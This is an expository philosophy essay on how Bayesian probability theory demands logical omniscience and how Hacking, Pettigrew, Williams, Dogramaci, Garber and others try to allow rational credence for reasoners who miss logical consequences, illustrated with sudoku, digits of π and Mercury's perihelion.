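# Rational belief without logical omniscience: how a reasoner who misses logical consequences can be consistent with its evidence

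## Why standard probability theory demands full deduction

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that uses probability theory to describe rational belief. It holds that beliefs come in degrees, and that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and change by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. The axioms require the agent to be certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what it is already certain of. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience, and no person or machine can meet it.

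Someone halfway through a sudoku does not meet standard probability theory's demand for full deduction. The rules and the printed clues together entail the digit in every empty cell. The solver has read and accepts both, but does not yet know which digit goes in the top left corner. Most people would say that she is reasoning well and has not finished. The standard theory counts her as incoherent, along with someone who is confident both that it is raining and that it is not. Since 1967 philosophers, and more recently computer scientists, have looked for a standard that separates these two cases by allowing an agent to be consistent with its evidence before it has drawn every conclusion.

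### Credences and the axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence h, written P(h), on a scale from 0 to 1. A primer by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey motivates the idea with the example of life on Mars. Someone who thinks intelligent life there is far less probable than very simple life can express that opinion by stating odds, but not by answering yes or no.

The mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov gave the theory its standard form in 1933, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*. For the purposes of belief, three axioms are enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives them roughly as follows:

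1. P(A) is never below 0 or above 1.
2. If A is a tautology, a sentence true by logic alone such as "it is raining or it is not raining", then P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

An agent whose credences obey these axioms is coherent. The difficulty arises because two of the three axioms use a logical term, "tautology" in one and "incompatible" in the other, and they apply even when the agent can't tell that a sentence is a tautology or that two sentences are incompatible.

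The theory also defines the credence in h given e, P(h given e), as P(h and e) divided by P(e). For a fair die, the chance of a high number (4, 5 or 6) given an even one is 2/3, because two of the three even faces are high. The last part of the theory is conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns e should adopt the old P(h given e) as the new credence in h. A player who learns only that the die came up even should therefore raise their credence in a high number from 1/2 to 2/3.

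### From the evidence to all its consequences

Logical omniscience follows from the probability axioms in a few lines. Suppose first that A and B are logically equivalent. Then A is incompatible with "not B", and "A or not B" is a tautology, so the second and third axioms give P(A) + P(not B) = 1. The same reasoning gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1. So P(A) = P(B), which means that equivalent sentences get equal credence.

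Now suppose that e entails h. Then h can be true in two ways, with e or without it, which makes h equivalent to "e, or else h and not e". The two halves are incompatible, so

P(h) = P(e) + P(h and not e).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(h) is at least P(e). A credence of 0.8 in the evidence therefore requires a credence of at least 0.8 in each of its consequences, and certainty of the evidence requires certainty of all of them. The same holds when the evidence is split into many pieces, because an agent certain of each clue must be certain of their conjunction. (The probability that at least one clue is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is false, and these are all zero.) These requirements apply whether or not anyone has found a proof of h from e.

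The same requirement applies to mathematics. The axioms of arithmetic are not tautologies, but an agent certain of them must also be certain of every theorem they entail, including those with proofs too long to fit in any library.

Conditionalization makes the problem worse. When e entails h, P(h given e) is 1, so an agent who learns e acquires all its consequences at once. Nor can an agent learn a theorem later. If t is a theorem, P(t) was already 1, so conditionalizing on t gives P(h and t) divided by 1, which equals P(h). Finding a proof therefore changes none of the agent's opinions, even if it took a decade. Many proofs in the history of science did change opinions, which is one reason for Garber's proposal to treat entailments as sentences one can doubt.

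### The same demand as a bet

The best-known argument for the axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats credences as prices. Consider a ticket that pays one dollar if h is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence 0.6 in h regards 60 cents as a fair price for the ticket and will buy or sell at that price. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. It buys both tickets for $1.20 and collects one dollar whether or not it rains, losing 20 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's own credences, that together lose money in every possibility considered. An agent whose credences violate the axioms is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

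A single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for an agent that is less than certain of a theorem. If its credence is 0.9, it will sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true for 90 cents. Because the theorem must be true, the agent loses ten cents on each ticket it sells.

The version of the argument with evidence uses two tickets. Suppose e entails h, and the agent has credence 0.8 in e but only 0.7 in h. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on e for 80 cents and buys a ticket on h from it for 70 cents. The agent has then paid ten cents more than it received, before either ticket is settled.

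| Case | Agent receives on e | Agent pays on h | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| e true, h true | $1.00 | $1.00 | loses $0.10 |
| e false, h true | nothing | $1.00 | loses $1.10 |
| e false, h false | nothing | nothing | loses $0.10 |
| e true, h false | $1.00 | nothing | gains $0.90 |

The loss is certain only because logic rules out the last row. An agent who has not noticed the entailment treats all four cases as possible, including one that pays 90 cents, and relative to those cases the two bets together are exactly fair. Coherence is always relative to a set of possibilities, and the standard theory uses the set of logically possible cases, whether or not the agent is in a position to exclude the others.

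This weakens the argument considerably, I think, especially in the theorem case. The bettor on rain can discover the trouble by adding two prices, but the seller of the theorem ticket has to find a proof, and the bookmaker who exploits the seller must have found one first (or been lucky). Losing to somebody who knows more is not usually a sign of irrationality. A defender of the axioms can answer that the bookmaker's advantage is special, since the seller already has all the information and could reach the proof by thinking. That is true, and the dispute then becomes how far a rational agent must account for conclusions it could reach but hasn't.

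The demand for full deduction does not depend on betting either. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) found the betting approach not fully satisfactory because it assumes either tiny stakes or a person for whom each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. He instead derived probabilities from postulates about choosing between acts, and arrived at the same requirement. His test for such postulates was how you would react if you noticed yourself violating one. The sudoku solver passes easily, because she writes down a 7 when she notices that the clues force it. But the test covers only violations that a person has noticed, so it doesn't help her decide what to believe about the corner cell before then.

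### A remote digit of π

Savage's examples of things a person might be uncertain about include whether an egg is rotten, the entire history of the universe, and the complete decimal expansion of π. He called the last example "a little anomalous", since a person could find out anything she does not know about π by thinking hard enough. In a footnote he inferred that a person whose behaviour is logical cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions. He concluded that George Pólya's programme for a theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures could never become fully formal, though he reported that de Finetti was more hopeful.

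In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), Savage described a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. He suspected that it could not, but was unable to prove this.

Standard probability theory cannot account for the value of a computation just by adding "compute" as one more act to choose from. Suppose the prize for naming the digit in the 10^100th decimal place of π is one dollar. Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses this digit as an example and reports what is probably the common reaction, a credence of about 1/10 in each of the ten candidates. With those credences, a guess is worth ten cents and knowing the digit is worth a dollar,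 so the computation is worth at most 90 cents, and anyone who would have to pay more should guess. But a coherent agent certain of the facts that define π has credence 1 in one digit and 0 in the other nine. The computation is worth nothing to this agent because it already has the answer. The theory therefore omits both the price of computation and the uncertainty that would make computation worth paying for.

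The philosopher Ian Hacking opened his paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published the same year, with Savage's passage about π. The paper started the literature on the problem. In it, Hacking distinguished three situations in which a person may not know a logical or mathematical fact.

In the first kind of case, an algorithm exists but requires too much computation. For example, there are known exact methods for computing π, but no computer could use them to reach the 10^100th digit. Similarly, a truth table can determine whether a sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" is a tautology, but the table doubles in length with each new component, so a sentence with 100 components needs about 10^30 rows.

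In the second situation, nobody knows a method for answering the question. π is normal in base 10 if all blocks of digits of the same length appear equally often in its expansion in the long run. Yuan called the normality of π "a wide open problem" in 2016, and as far as is publicly known, no accepted proof has settled it since. Computing more digits cannot settle it, because any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. An algorithm that gives the right answer trivially exists, since either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct. But nobody knows which one it is, so its existence doesn't help an agent decide what to believe.

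In the third, no algorithm can exist for the whole class of questions. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure decides, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of each logical truth, but if a sentence is not a logical truth, the search may run forever, and the searcher can never be sure that it is time to give up. An agent with credence 1 in the logical truths and in nothing else would amount to such a procedure, so no algorithm can implement that agent, however much time it has or however fast the hardware is.

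If the first situation were the only one, the standard theory's assumption of omniscience could be treated as an idealization that better machines approach, like the frictionless plane. The third situation makes that comparison much harder to defend.

### Why sentences must carry the probabilities

Textbooks often assign probabilities to events or propositions rather than sentences. For Savage, an event is a set of states, where a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Philosophers similarly treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Either choice works for examples about eggs or dice, but the choice matters for logical ignorance, because logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds and so express a single proposition with a single probability.

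Every theorem is true in all possible worlds. So "2 + 2 = 4" and the correct statement about the 10^100th digit of π both correspond to the set of all worlds, and a function that assigns numbers to sets must give them the same number. Weakening the axioms doesn't change this, because the framework represents both statements as one set even when a person has different opinions about them. Similarly, in the sudoku, "the clues are as printed" and "the clues are as printed and the corner is a 7" are true in the same worlds, though the solver is certain of the first and unsure of the second.

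Savage's own example does not fit easily into this format. If someone is uncertain about the expansion of π, the states should be the expansions it might have, and all but one of these are logically impossible. We could admit them as impossible worlds, but we would then need to specify which impossible worlds there are. The natural way to describe one is to list the sentences that hold in it, so the account would rely on sentences again.

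If P is defined on sentences, it can give 1 to one theorem and 0.1 to another, and so represent logical ignorance. But the full axioms rule this out, since they force equal credence on equivalent sentences, as shown above. An account of limited reasoners must therefore both use sentences and relax the axioms.

### Too little logic or too much

Applied to sentences, standard probability theory assigns a probability to every sentence and requires the agent to be certain of every logical fact. The agent therefore never learns a new logical fact, and the theory leaves the agent's thinking unmodelled. Any rival theory has to take a position on each of these four points, and it is surprisingly hard to say how much weaker than the standard theory it should be.

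A theory that drops the logical requirements altogether, and requires only that credences lie between 0 and 1, permits a credence of 0.9 in "it is raining and windy" alongside 0.2 in "it is raining". It also permits 0.9 in both a sentence and its negation, and different credences in "A and B" and "B and A". Such a theory would count the sudoku solver as rational, but it would count everyone else as rational too, and a reasoner would be consistent with the evidence merely by having recorded it.

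The natural response, requiring only the logical steps that anyone can see, still forces the agent to be certain of every logical truth. Under this weaker requirement, the agent is certain of each axiom of a standard logical system, all of which fit a short list of recognizable patterns. If it is certain of A and of "if A then B", it is also certain of B. Both demands look modest, and a person who openly flouted the second would seem confused. But in some textbook systems for first-order logic, every line of a proof is either an axiom or the result of applying that one rule to two earlier lines. The agent is therefore certain of every line of such a proof, however long it is, and every logical truth is the last line of one.

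Equalities behave in the same way. Savage lists six simple laws for combining events, including that the order of A and B does not matter and that "A and A" amounts to A, and points out that many less obvious laws follow from them by substitution alone. He derives in six steps the law that a contradiction joined by "and" to anything is still a contradiction. Suppose a theory requires equal credence in any two sentences that differ by one application of these laws, whether to a whole sentence or to part of a longer one. Equality is transitive, so the theory also requires equal credence in sentences that are a thousand applications apart. The six laws are enough to connect any two sentences that a truth table would show to be equivalent.

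An agent that slightly doubts each step of a deduction doesn't have to be certain of the conclusion. If it is certain of A but has credence only 0.99 in "if A then B", the axioms guarantee a credence of only 0.99 in B, and after a hundred such steps they guarantee nothing. But this agent doubts even the simplest steps of logic, which few people would call reasoning well with limited means. An agent that is certain of the obvious steps but uncertain of where they lead must violate the axioms at some step, and the theory needs a rule for where that is allowed.

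## Hacking's proposal that possible means not known to be false

Under Hacking's rule, a person may break an axiom when she does not know the logical fact it depends on. Hacking replaced the terms "tautology" and "incompatible" in the axioms with terms that depend on what a particular person knows, and kept almost everything else, including the bets and conditionalization.

### Axioms that depend on what a person knows

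In this account, probabilities attach to the sentences of what Hacking called a personal language, a stock of sentences belonging to one person. He used "know" in the sense of an examiner, who finds out what candidates know from the answers they can give. A candidate who can state every premise of a proof but has never reached the conclusion does not know the conclusion, even though it follows from things she knows.

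A sentence is personally possible if the person does not know it to be false. The weakened theory keeps the scale from 0 to 1 and puts a condition on the other two axioms:

- If the person knows that A is a logical truth, then P(A) = 1.
- If the person knows that A and B are incompatible, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, restates the conditions without mentioning logic. A person who knows A, however they know it, should be certain of A, and the addition rule applies whenever they know that A and B are not both true. This form is more useful for the sudoku solver, since most of what she knows about the grid is not a truth of logic.

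Suppose she has narrowed the corner cell down to a 4 or a 7. The clues force a 7, but she has not seen this, so a credence of 0.5 in each digit breaks no rule. Credences of 0.8 in each would break one, because she knows that a cell holds only one digit, and her credence in "4 or 7" would therefore have to be 1.6, which is more than 1. Under the weakened axioms, then, she can miss a consequence of the clues, but her credences must still fit what she knows. The axioms also permit the common reaction to the 10^100th digit of π, which is to give each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10. For anyone who knows that exactly one of the digits is right, these credences must add up to 1, and they do.

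### From personal to divine possibility

Hacking listed six readings of "possible", running from the personal to the divine. Readings along such a scale differ in who rules out possibilities and with what resources. Someone who has just read a problem asking her to multiply two eight-digit numbers has millions of billions of possible answers. Multiplying the two final digits tells her the last digit of the product and removes nine tenths of the candidates. With a pencil and an hour, she could remove all but one. For the 10^100th digit of π, all the mathematicians and computers in the world together cannot rule out any of the ten candidates, and it would take a being with unlimited computing power to identify the right one. A being that knew everything, including empirical facts as well as mathematics, would count only true sentences as possible.

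Each reading of "possible" supplies a set of possibilities and therefore a version of coherence. The standard theory describes someone with unlimited powers of reasoning but ordinary powers of observation, which is an odd point at which to stop idealizing. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues against stopping there, beginning with the most demanding standard, on which a choice is irrational whenever some alternative was in fact better. That standard confuses the rational choice with the best one, since nobody can be blamed for missing facts she had no way of knowing.

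A more lenient standard would condemn a choice only if some alternative is better in every metaphysically possible world, meaning every way things could really have been. Stokely Carmichael, the American civil rights leader, later took the name Kwame Ture, so Carmichael is Ture in every such world. But someone who has never heard of the change of name can still sensibly bet as if they were two men. Pettigrew argues that the same excuse is available to someone who has not reasoned long enough to rule out a logically impossible world, such as one where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. A choice is irrational when some alternative is better in every world the person herself has left open.

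### Learning a lemma

If credence in an unproved theorem can be below 1, proving the theorem can change other credences. For example, a mathematician might be working on a conjecture h that would be easier to prove with a lemma t. Her credence is 0.5 in t, 0.4 in "h and t" and 0.1 in "h and not t", so her credence in h is 0.5. When she proves t, conditionalization raises her credence in h to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In the standard theory, the proof would not change her credences. Hacking's account needs no special rule for logical discoveries, because she updates on the lemma just as she would on learning that it had rained.

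The account assumes that the mathematician's credence in h after she learns t equals P(h given t). The axioms don't imply this, because P(h given t) is only a ratio of two credences she has now. Hacking was among the first to state this assumption explicitly, and he called it the dynamic assumption of the theory.

Under the weakened axioms, each use of conditionalization relies on a small amount of logic that the person has to know. For example, after learning t she should be certain of t, so the ratio of P(t and t) to P(t) must be 1, which holds only if she gives "t and t" the same credence as t. The weakened axioms guarantee this only if she knows that the two sentences are equivalent, which everyone does in this case.

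### What an inference is worth

Savage had asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. Hacking answered with the example of a person whose credences in three candidate answers to a binary multiplication are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. She will win $2 if she correctly names the first or second answer, and $4 if she correctly names the third.

Any guess is worth 80 cents to her, since 0.4 × $2 and 0.2 × $4 come to the same amount. If she calculates, she will name the right answer whichever it is, so before costs she can expect

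0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40.

The calculation is therefore worth $1.60 to her. If each inference costs her 25 cents, six cost $1.50 and seven cost $1.75, so calculating pays only if it takes six inferences or fewer.

She doesn't have to work out the full answer. Suppose a shortcut would tell her only whether the third answer is right. Her credence that it is right is 0.2, and in that case she would collect $4. Otherwise, she would have credence 0.5 in each of the other two answers, and a guess would be worth $1. Her expected winnings with the shortcut are therefore $1.60, twice the value of guessing now, so the shortcut is worth 80 cents, or three inferences.

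The principle behind both sums is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in the same year as Hacking's paper. Pettigrew adds that Savage seems to have had the result already in the 1950s. Suppose a person is about to choose an act, and can first find out for free which of several cases E₁, E₂ and so on is the actual one. Suppose too that she will conditionalize on the answer. Write U(a, E) for the expected value of act a in case E. If she asks first, she can choose the best act for each case, and her expectation is

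the sum over all cases of P(E) × (the highest U(a, E) that any act offers).

If she doesn't ask, she must choose one act for all cases, and the best she can expect is

the highest value, over all acts, of the sum of P(E) × U(a, E).

The first figure is never lower than the second, because the act chosen for each case does at least as well in that case as the act chosen for all of them. It is higher if some answer she thinks possible would make another act better than her present choice. Free information therefore never has negative expected value, and when information has a price, she should pay at most the difference between the two figures.

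Under Hacking's weakened axioms, someone who never thinks learns hardly any logic and so has hardly any constraints to violate, which seems to reward laziness. Good's theorem gives us grounds to criticize her anyway, for not doing some thinking whose value to her outweighed the effort. Pettigrew develops this into a standard that varies from person to person. He has taught De Morgan's laws (which relate "not", "and" and "or") for years and can recall a derivation with almost no effort, so he would be irrational to doubt them, while a first-year student who has just met truth tables might not be.

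This criticism applies to fewer people than it should, because the value of thinking depends on the thinker's own credences. If the three credences in the binary example are changed to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, guessing is worth $1.96 and calculating $2.02. Calculating then adds only 6 cents, and even a single inference costs more than that. If the first answer is wrong, this person had the greatest need to calculate, but the theory excuses her because she was already confident.

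Savage had suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, and it could indeed lead to a regress. The person in Hacking's example has to decide whether to calculate the product. To decide well, it seems she must first work out that calculating is worth $1.60, which itself takes several multiplications and additions. At 25 cents each, these would use up most of the gain. Perhaps she should first work out whether they are worth doing, and so on without end.

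Hacking's framework offers a way to stop the regress. The figure of $1.60 follows from her credences and the prizes, just as the digit of π follows from the definition of π, but she need not know either. If she has not calculated the value of calculating, she does not know it, and personal coherence does not require her to find out. At some point she acts without calculating further, and her credences at that moment can be fully coherent.

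However, this answer weakens the charge of laziness. Suppose she guesses without ever considering whether calculating is worth the effort. By Good's theorem, she should have calculated. But she could have failed to meet this standard without knowing it, and the reason for giving up logical omniscience was that people should not be held responsible for such failures. We could criticize only people who could see at a glance that thinking would be worthwhile, as we do in practice, but the theory would then need an account of what a person can see at a glance.

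### A bookmaker with no extra knowledge

Hacking also adapted the Dutch book argument, with a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent. The theorem is that if the agent's credences obey the weakened axioms, such a bookmaker cannot assemble a set of bets that he knows will win.

In the earlier example, with tickets on the evidence e and its consequence h, the bookmaker loses only if e is true and h is false. If neither party has noticed that e entails h, he has to allow for that case and cannot regard his profit as certain. But if an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the bookmaker can be certain of a profit using only what the agent already knows. This version of the argument counts people as irrational only when their own knowledge is enough to show that they will lose, so it avoids the complaint that losing to a better-informed opponent isn't irrational.

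Abner Shimony introduced a stricter test in 1955, which Hacking (1968) discussed in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence*, a year after his main paper. By Shimony's definition, betting rates are strictly incoherent if some set of bets at those rates can at best leave the agent even and, in at least one possible case, makes the agent lose. If "possible" means personally possible, someone who is certain of an unproved conjecture fails the test. She will pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the conjecture is true. At best she gets her dollar back, and for all she knows she will lose it. The weakened axioms alone do not rule out her certainty, because they require certainty in some cases but never forbid it.

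### The same argument without money

A second argument for the probability axioms is based on distance from the truth rather than on losing money. One set of credences accuracy dominates another if it scores closer to the truth in every possibility considered. According to this argument, credences are irrational if some alternative dominates them. Pettigrew applies Hacking's idea to this argument.

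A common way to score a credence is by its squared error, the square of its distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in a theorem t.

| Credence in t | Score if t is true | Score if t is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only logically possible worlds count, the last column drops out. A credence of 0.8 then scores better than 0.7 in every world, and 1 scores best. If it is personally possible that t is false, the last column stays. Compared with 0.7, any higher credence then scores worse if t is false, and any lower one scores worse if t is true. No credence dominates 0.7, so the argument does not rule it out.

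The resulting norm is Personal Probabilism. In each personally possible world, every sentence the person has an opinion about is either true, which counts as 1, or false, which counts as 0. Her credences satisfy the norm if there is one set of weights on the worlds, adding up to 1, for which her credence in each sentence is the weighted average of its values. De Finetti proved that credences are open to a Dutch book, relative to a given set of worlds, exactly when they are not such an average. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that these are also exactly the credences that some alternative dominates, under squared error and a family of similar scores. Neither proof requires the worlds to be logically possible.

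Pettigrew's main example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". For someone who has not noticed this, all eight combinations of true and false are possible, and any three credences are allowed. If she notices it, she can rule out the four worlds in which C and "A or B" differ in truth value. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in either part and no higher than their sum. If she also discovers that A and B are incompatible, she can rule out the world in which both are true, and her credence in C must equal the sum. This is what the standard axiom requires, and it applies to her now because she has learned the facts it relies on.

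She learned that "C is the same as A or B", but she had credences only in A, B and C, and none in that sentence. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't apply here because it needs a prior credence in what she learned. Pettigrew's rule, superconditioning, removes the worlds she has excluded and scales up the weights of the rest until they add up to 1 again. Suppose she already knows what C is and is about to find out whether A and B are both true.

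| World | Weight before | Weight after learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her credence in A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, in B from 2/3 to 3/5, and in "A or B" from 3/4 to 7/10. If a person plans to change her credences in a way that no choice of weights can reproduce, she exposes herself to a set of bets, some placed now and some later, that together lose in every world she has left open.

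Good's theorem also has an accuracy version. Before checking the theorem, the person with credence 0.7 in t expects a squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she finds out whether t is true, her error will be 0. She therefore expects checking to make her more accurate, even if no money depends on t. How much effort she should put into checking depends on how much she cares about accuracy, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

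### Doubt about logic itself

Hacking's agent doubts whether a sentence follows, but a person may also doubt whether the rules of logic are right. Williams's *Rational Illogicality* begins with the liar sentence L, which reads "L is not true". If L is true, then things are as it says, so it is not true. If L is not true, then things are as it says, so it is true. So "L or not L" leads to a contradiction either way. Williams imagines two philosophers who respond differently. Ada gives up classical logic and rejects "L or not L" completely. Beth keeps classical logic, is certain of "L or not L", and gives up the assumption that L is true exactly when things are as L says. A listener who finds both cases equally strong gives "L or not L" a credence of 0.5.

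If rationality requires people to follow the correct logic, whichever it is, the listener is irrational by both Ada's standards and Beth's. Williams thinks this verdict is wrong and that logic does not set the requirements of rationality. His replacement, doxastic probabilism, has the same mathematical form as Personal Probabilism but uses the worlds that are doxastically possible for the person, meaning the ways things might be according to her own beliefs. A world can be any assignment of truth values, however illogical. The listener gives half her weight to a world where Beth is right and half to one where Ada is right, and the average is 0.5.

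Williams does not define doxastic possibility. He takes it as basic and links it only to what the person would say "must" be so, and Dogramaci argues that this leaves the view without content. Suppose someone says that there is half a chance of rain tomorrow, half a chance of snow, and three quarters of a chance of one or the other. That looks like a mistake in addition, but we can always describe her as thinking that it might both rain and snow, which makes her figures consistent. Since nothing counts against the second description and it makes her rational, Dogramaci holds that it will always be the correct one, so nobody can violate the norm. Likewise, a logic student who has followed a correct proof and is certain of every premise can say that for her the conclusion might still be false.

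In comments that Dogramaci reports, Williams suggested that a person's doxastic possibilities might depend on more than her current opinions. For instance, if she has accepted classical logic, no contradiction is possible for her, even if she says one might be true. This gives the norm some content but brings back the original problem. Someone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, even without a proof. Williams acknowledged the difficulty and did not claim to have solved the whole problem of logical omniscience.

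Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused two claims. There is no sentence that everyone must be certain of, but it doesn't follow that each person is free to doubt every sentence. Pettigrew has verified "if p then q, then if not q then not p" many times, so he has excluded the worlds where it is false and must be certain of it. He could still fail to be certain if the process that turns his proofs into credences malfunctioned and left him with a credence of 0.5. This seems to me a good defence of personal possibility, because whether someone has worked through a proof is a fact about her history, which she cannot change by saying "it might be false". It doesn't help Williams's version much, since his possibilities don't depend in this way on what the person has done.

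### The inference nobody would excuse

The philosopher David Christensen describes Kelly, who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but has not concluded that she is in danger. Christensen invented the example to defend logical omniscience as an ideal, but it is also a problem for Hacking. Hacking accepted that a person can know p, know "if p then q", and know how to use the rule that leads from the two to q, yet not know q because she has not put them together. His axioms therefore allow Kelly to be certain of both premises and have a credence of 0.5 that she is in danger. Her doubt is hard to excuse, but the weakened axioms treat it the same way as doubt about a theorem with a long proof, which is excusable.

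The axioms make Kelly's doubt about q harder to maintain than it looks. Logicians usually read "if p then q" as "not p, or q". Kelly has credence 1 in that sentence and 0 in "not p". If she knows that "not p" and q are not both true, the addition rule gives 1 = 0 + P(q), so she must be certain of q. She can infer that they are not both true from p alone, since p makes "not p" false. She can therefore doubt q only if she has missed this other obvious step too. That is quite possible in the examiner's sense of "know", so the objection still holds, but it now applies to someone who has overlooked two things.

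Pettigrew's version handles the case differently, because in it a person excludes whole worlds. Kelly starts with eight.

| p | if p then q | q | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | nothing |
| true | true | false | understanding "if" |
| true | false | true or false | knowing "if p then q" |
| false | true or false | true or false | knowing p |

If Kelly understands "if", only the world in the first row remains, and she must be certain that she is in danger. That is the right verdict about Kelly, but the same reasoning applies to the sudoku solver. The solver knows the clues and the rules, and she can see how each rule applies to each row, column and box. Each piece of this knowledge excludes some worlds, and the pieces together exclude every world in which the corner is not a 7. Personal Probabilism would then require her to be certain that the corner is a 7 before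 she has worked it out.

Pettigrew considers a similar objection, that the theory replaces logical omniscience with omniscience about one's own possibilities. He answers that a person cannot rule out every world where a sentence is false without realizing that she has done so. This is plausible if she rules them out with a single proof, but doubtful if she does so through dozens of separate pieces of knowledge, none of which is about the conclusion. He could reply that the solver excludes a world only when she sees what is wrong with it. But then "excluding a world" would just mean drawing the inference, and Pettigrew leaves it to other theories to describe how people do that.

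Dogramaci changes the axioms instead. He replaces "knows" with "can know", partly so that people cannot escape a requirement by refusing to believe the obvious. On his account, a person can know whatever follows from her knowledge by a simple step, such as the one Kelly fails to take, but cannot know Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof. This makes Kelly irrational, but not the solver.

A long proof consists of simple steps, so requiring every simple step would again require logical omniscience. Two features of Dogramaci's proposal guard against this. First, the requirements apply only to sentences that the person is considering or ought to be considering, a restriction he takes from Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. Second, Dogramaci's basic rules concern reasoning over time. They tell a person to revise one credence on the basis of something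 else she is considering, so she can take the steps of a proof one after another, and she breaks no rule if she has not yet reached the fortieth. Dogramaci leaves "simple" undefined and suggests a list of familiar rules, which is probably enough for Kelly but gives little guidance about steps that are easy for a logician and hard for everyone else. Haim Gaifman's alternative avoids the question of which steps are easy by fixing in advance which sentences a proof may use.

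Another option is to give up the assumption that a person has one set of credences. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. Their theory requires each function to be coherent enough that obvious logical information becomes available, batch by batch, as the person's attention shifts. Kelly might then have access to the fact that cubs mean danger when answering a quiz about bears, and to the fact that there is a cub in front of her when choosing a path, without having access to both for either task. This is a believable description of absent-mindedness. The line between excusable and inexcusable ignorance then depends on what counts as "obvious", just as it depends on what counts as "simple" in Dogramaci's account.

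In a 2026 reply, *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz questions the evidence that all these proposals start from. Schwarz points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we don't simply observe that people have credences below 1 in necessary truths. We observe that someone says she doesn't know the twelfth digit of π, complains about her change after miscounting it, or makes a stupid move at chess. A theory might explain all this while leaving her credence in every necessary truth at 1. That is a fair warning against treating low credence in a theorem as a plain fact, but Hacking's example adds the observation that people pay for calculations. A theory that gives someone credence 1 in the right product from the start has to explain why she would pay to have it calculated.

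## Garber's proposal to treat entailments as sentences one can doubt

Calculations also change what scientists believe about the world. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, by showing that it explains why Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory could account for. Astronomers had known about the extra shift for more than fifty years, so nobody learned anything new about Mercury in 1915. The philosopher Clark Glymour points out in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) that other physicists still found the argument enormously forceful.

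### Evidence that everyone already had

Glymour showed that standard probability theory has no room for such an argument. By the definition of P(h given e),

P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e given h) / P(e).

Let h be general relativity and e the shift of Mercury's perihelion. In 1915 e was old evidence, so P(e) = 1. An agent who is certain of e is also certain of e given h, so P(e given h) = 1. Bayes' theorem then gives P(h given e) = P(h), so conditionalizing on e doesn't change the agent's credence in general relativity. The same problem arises for Copernicus, who relied on observations made over millennia, and for Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already found.

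Admitting some doubt about e hardly helps. If P(e) is 0.99 and h entails e, conditioning on e raises a credence of 0.4 in h only to 0.4/0.99, or about 0.404.

Physicists could perhaps use the credence in e that they would have had if they had not known it, but Glymour doubted that there is any such credence for Mercury's orbit. We do something like this with coins when, after seeing two heads and a tail, we judge a hypothesis about the coin by how probable it made that result before the tosses. For Mercury, Le Verrier calculated the unexplained shift in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both men added up only the first terms of an infinite series without proving that the series converges, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Doolittle used a different method and got almost the same figure as Newcomb. Belief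 in e grew over decades, and there is no obvious date to go back to. Bas van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, adds that astronomers could have missed the shift only if nineteenth-century science had gone very differently, and nobody can say how scientists with that history would have received Einstein's theory.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Daniel Garber was willing to assume that some version of this idea explains why we still call Mercury's orbit evidence for general relativity, long after it stopped raising anyone's confidence in the theory. But the idea can't explain why Einstein's own confidence rose in 1915.

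Garber noticed that old evidence does not always have this effect. If a scientist designs h to yield e, and knows from the start that it does, her initial credence in h already reflects this, so citing e afterwards does not raise it. Her confidence rises when she forms h with other things in mind and only later learns that it entails e. A logically omniscient agent could never learn this later, because she would see everything h entails as soon as she considered it.

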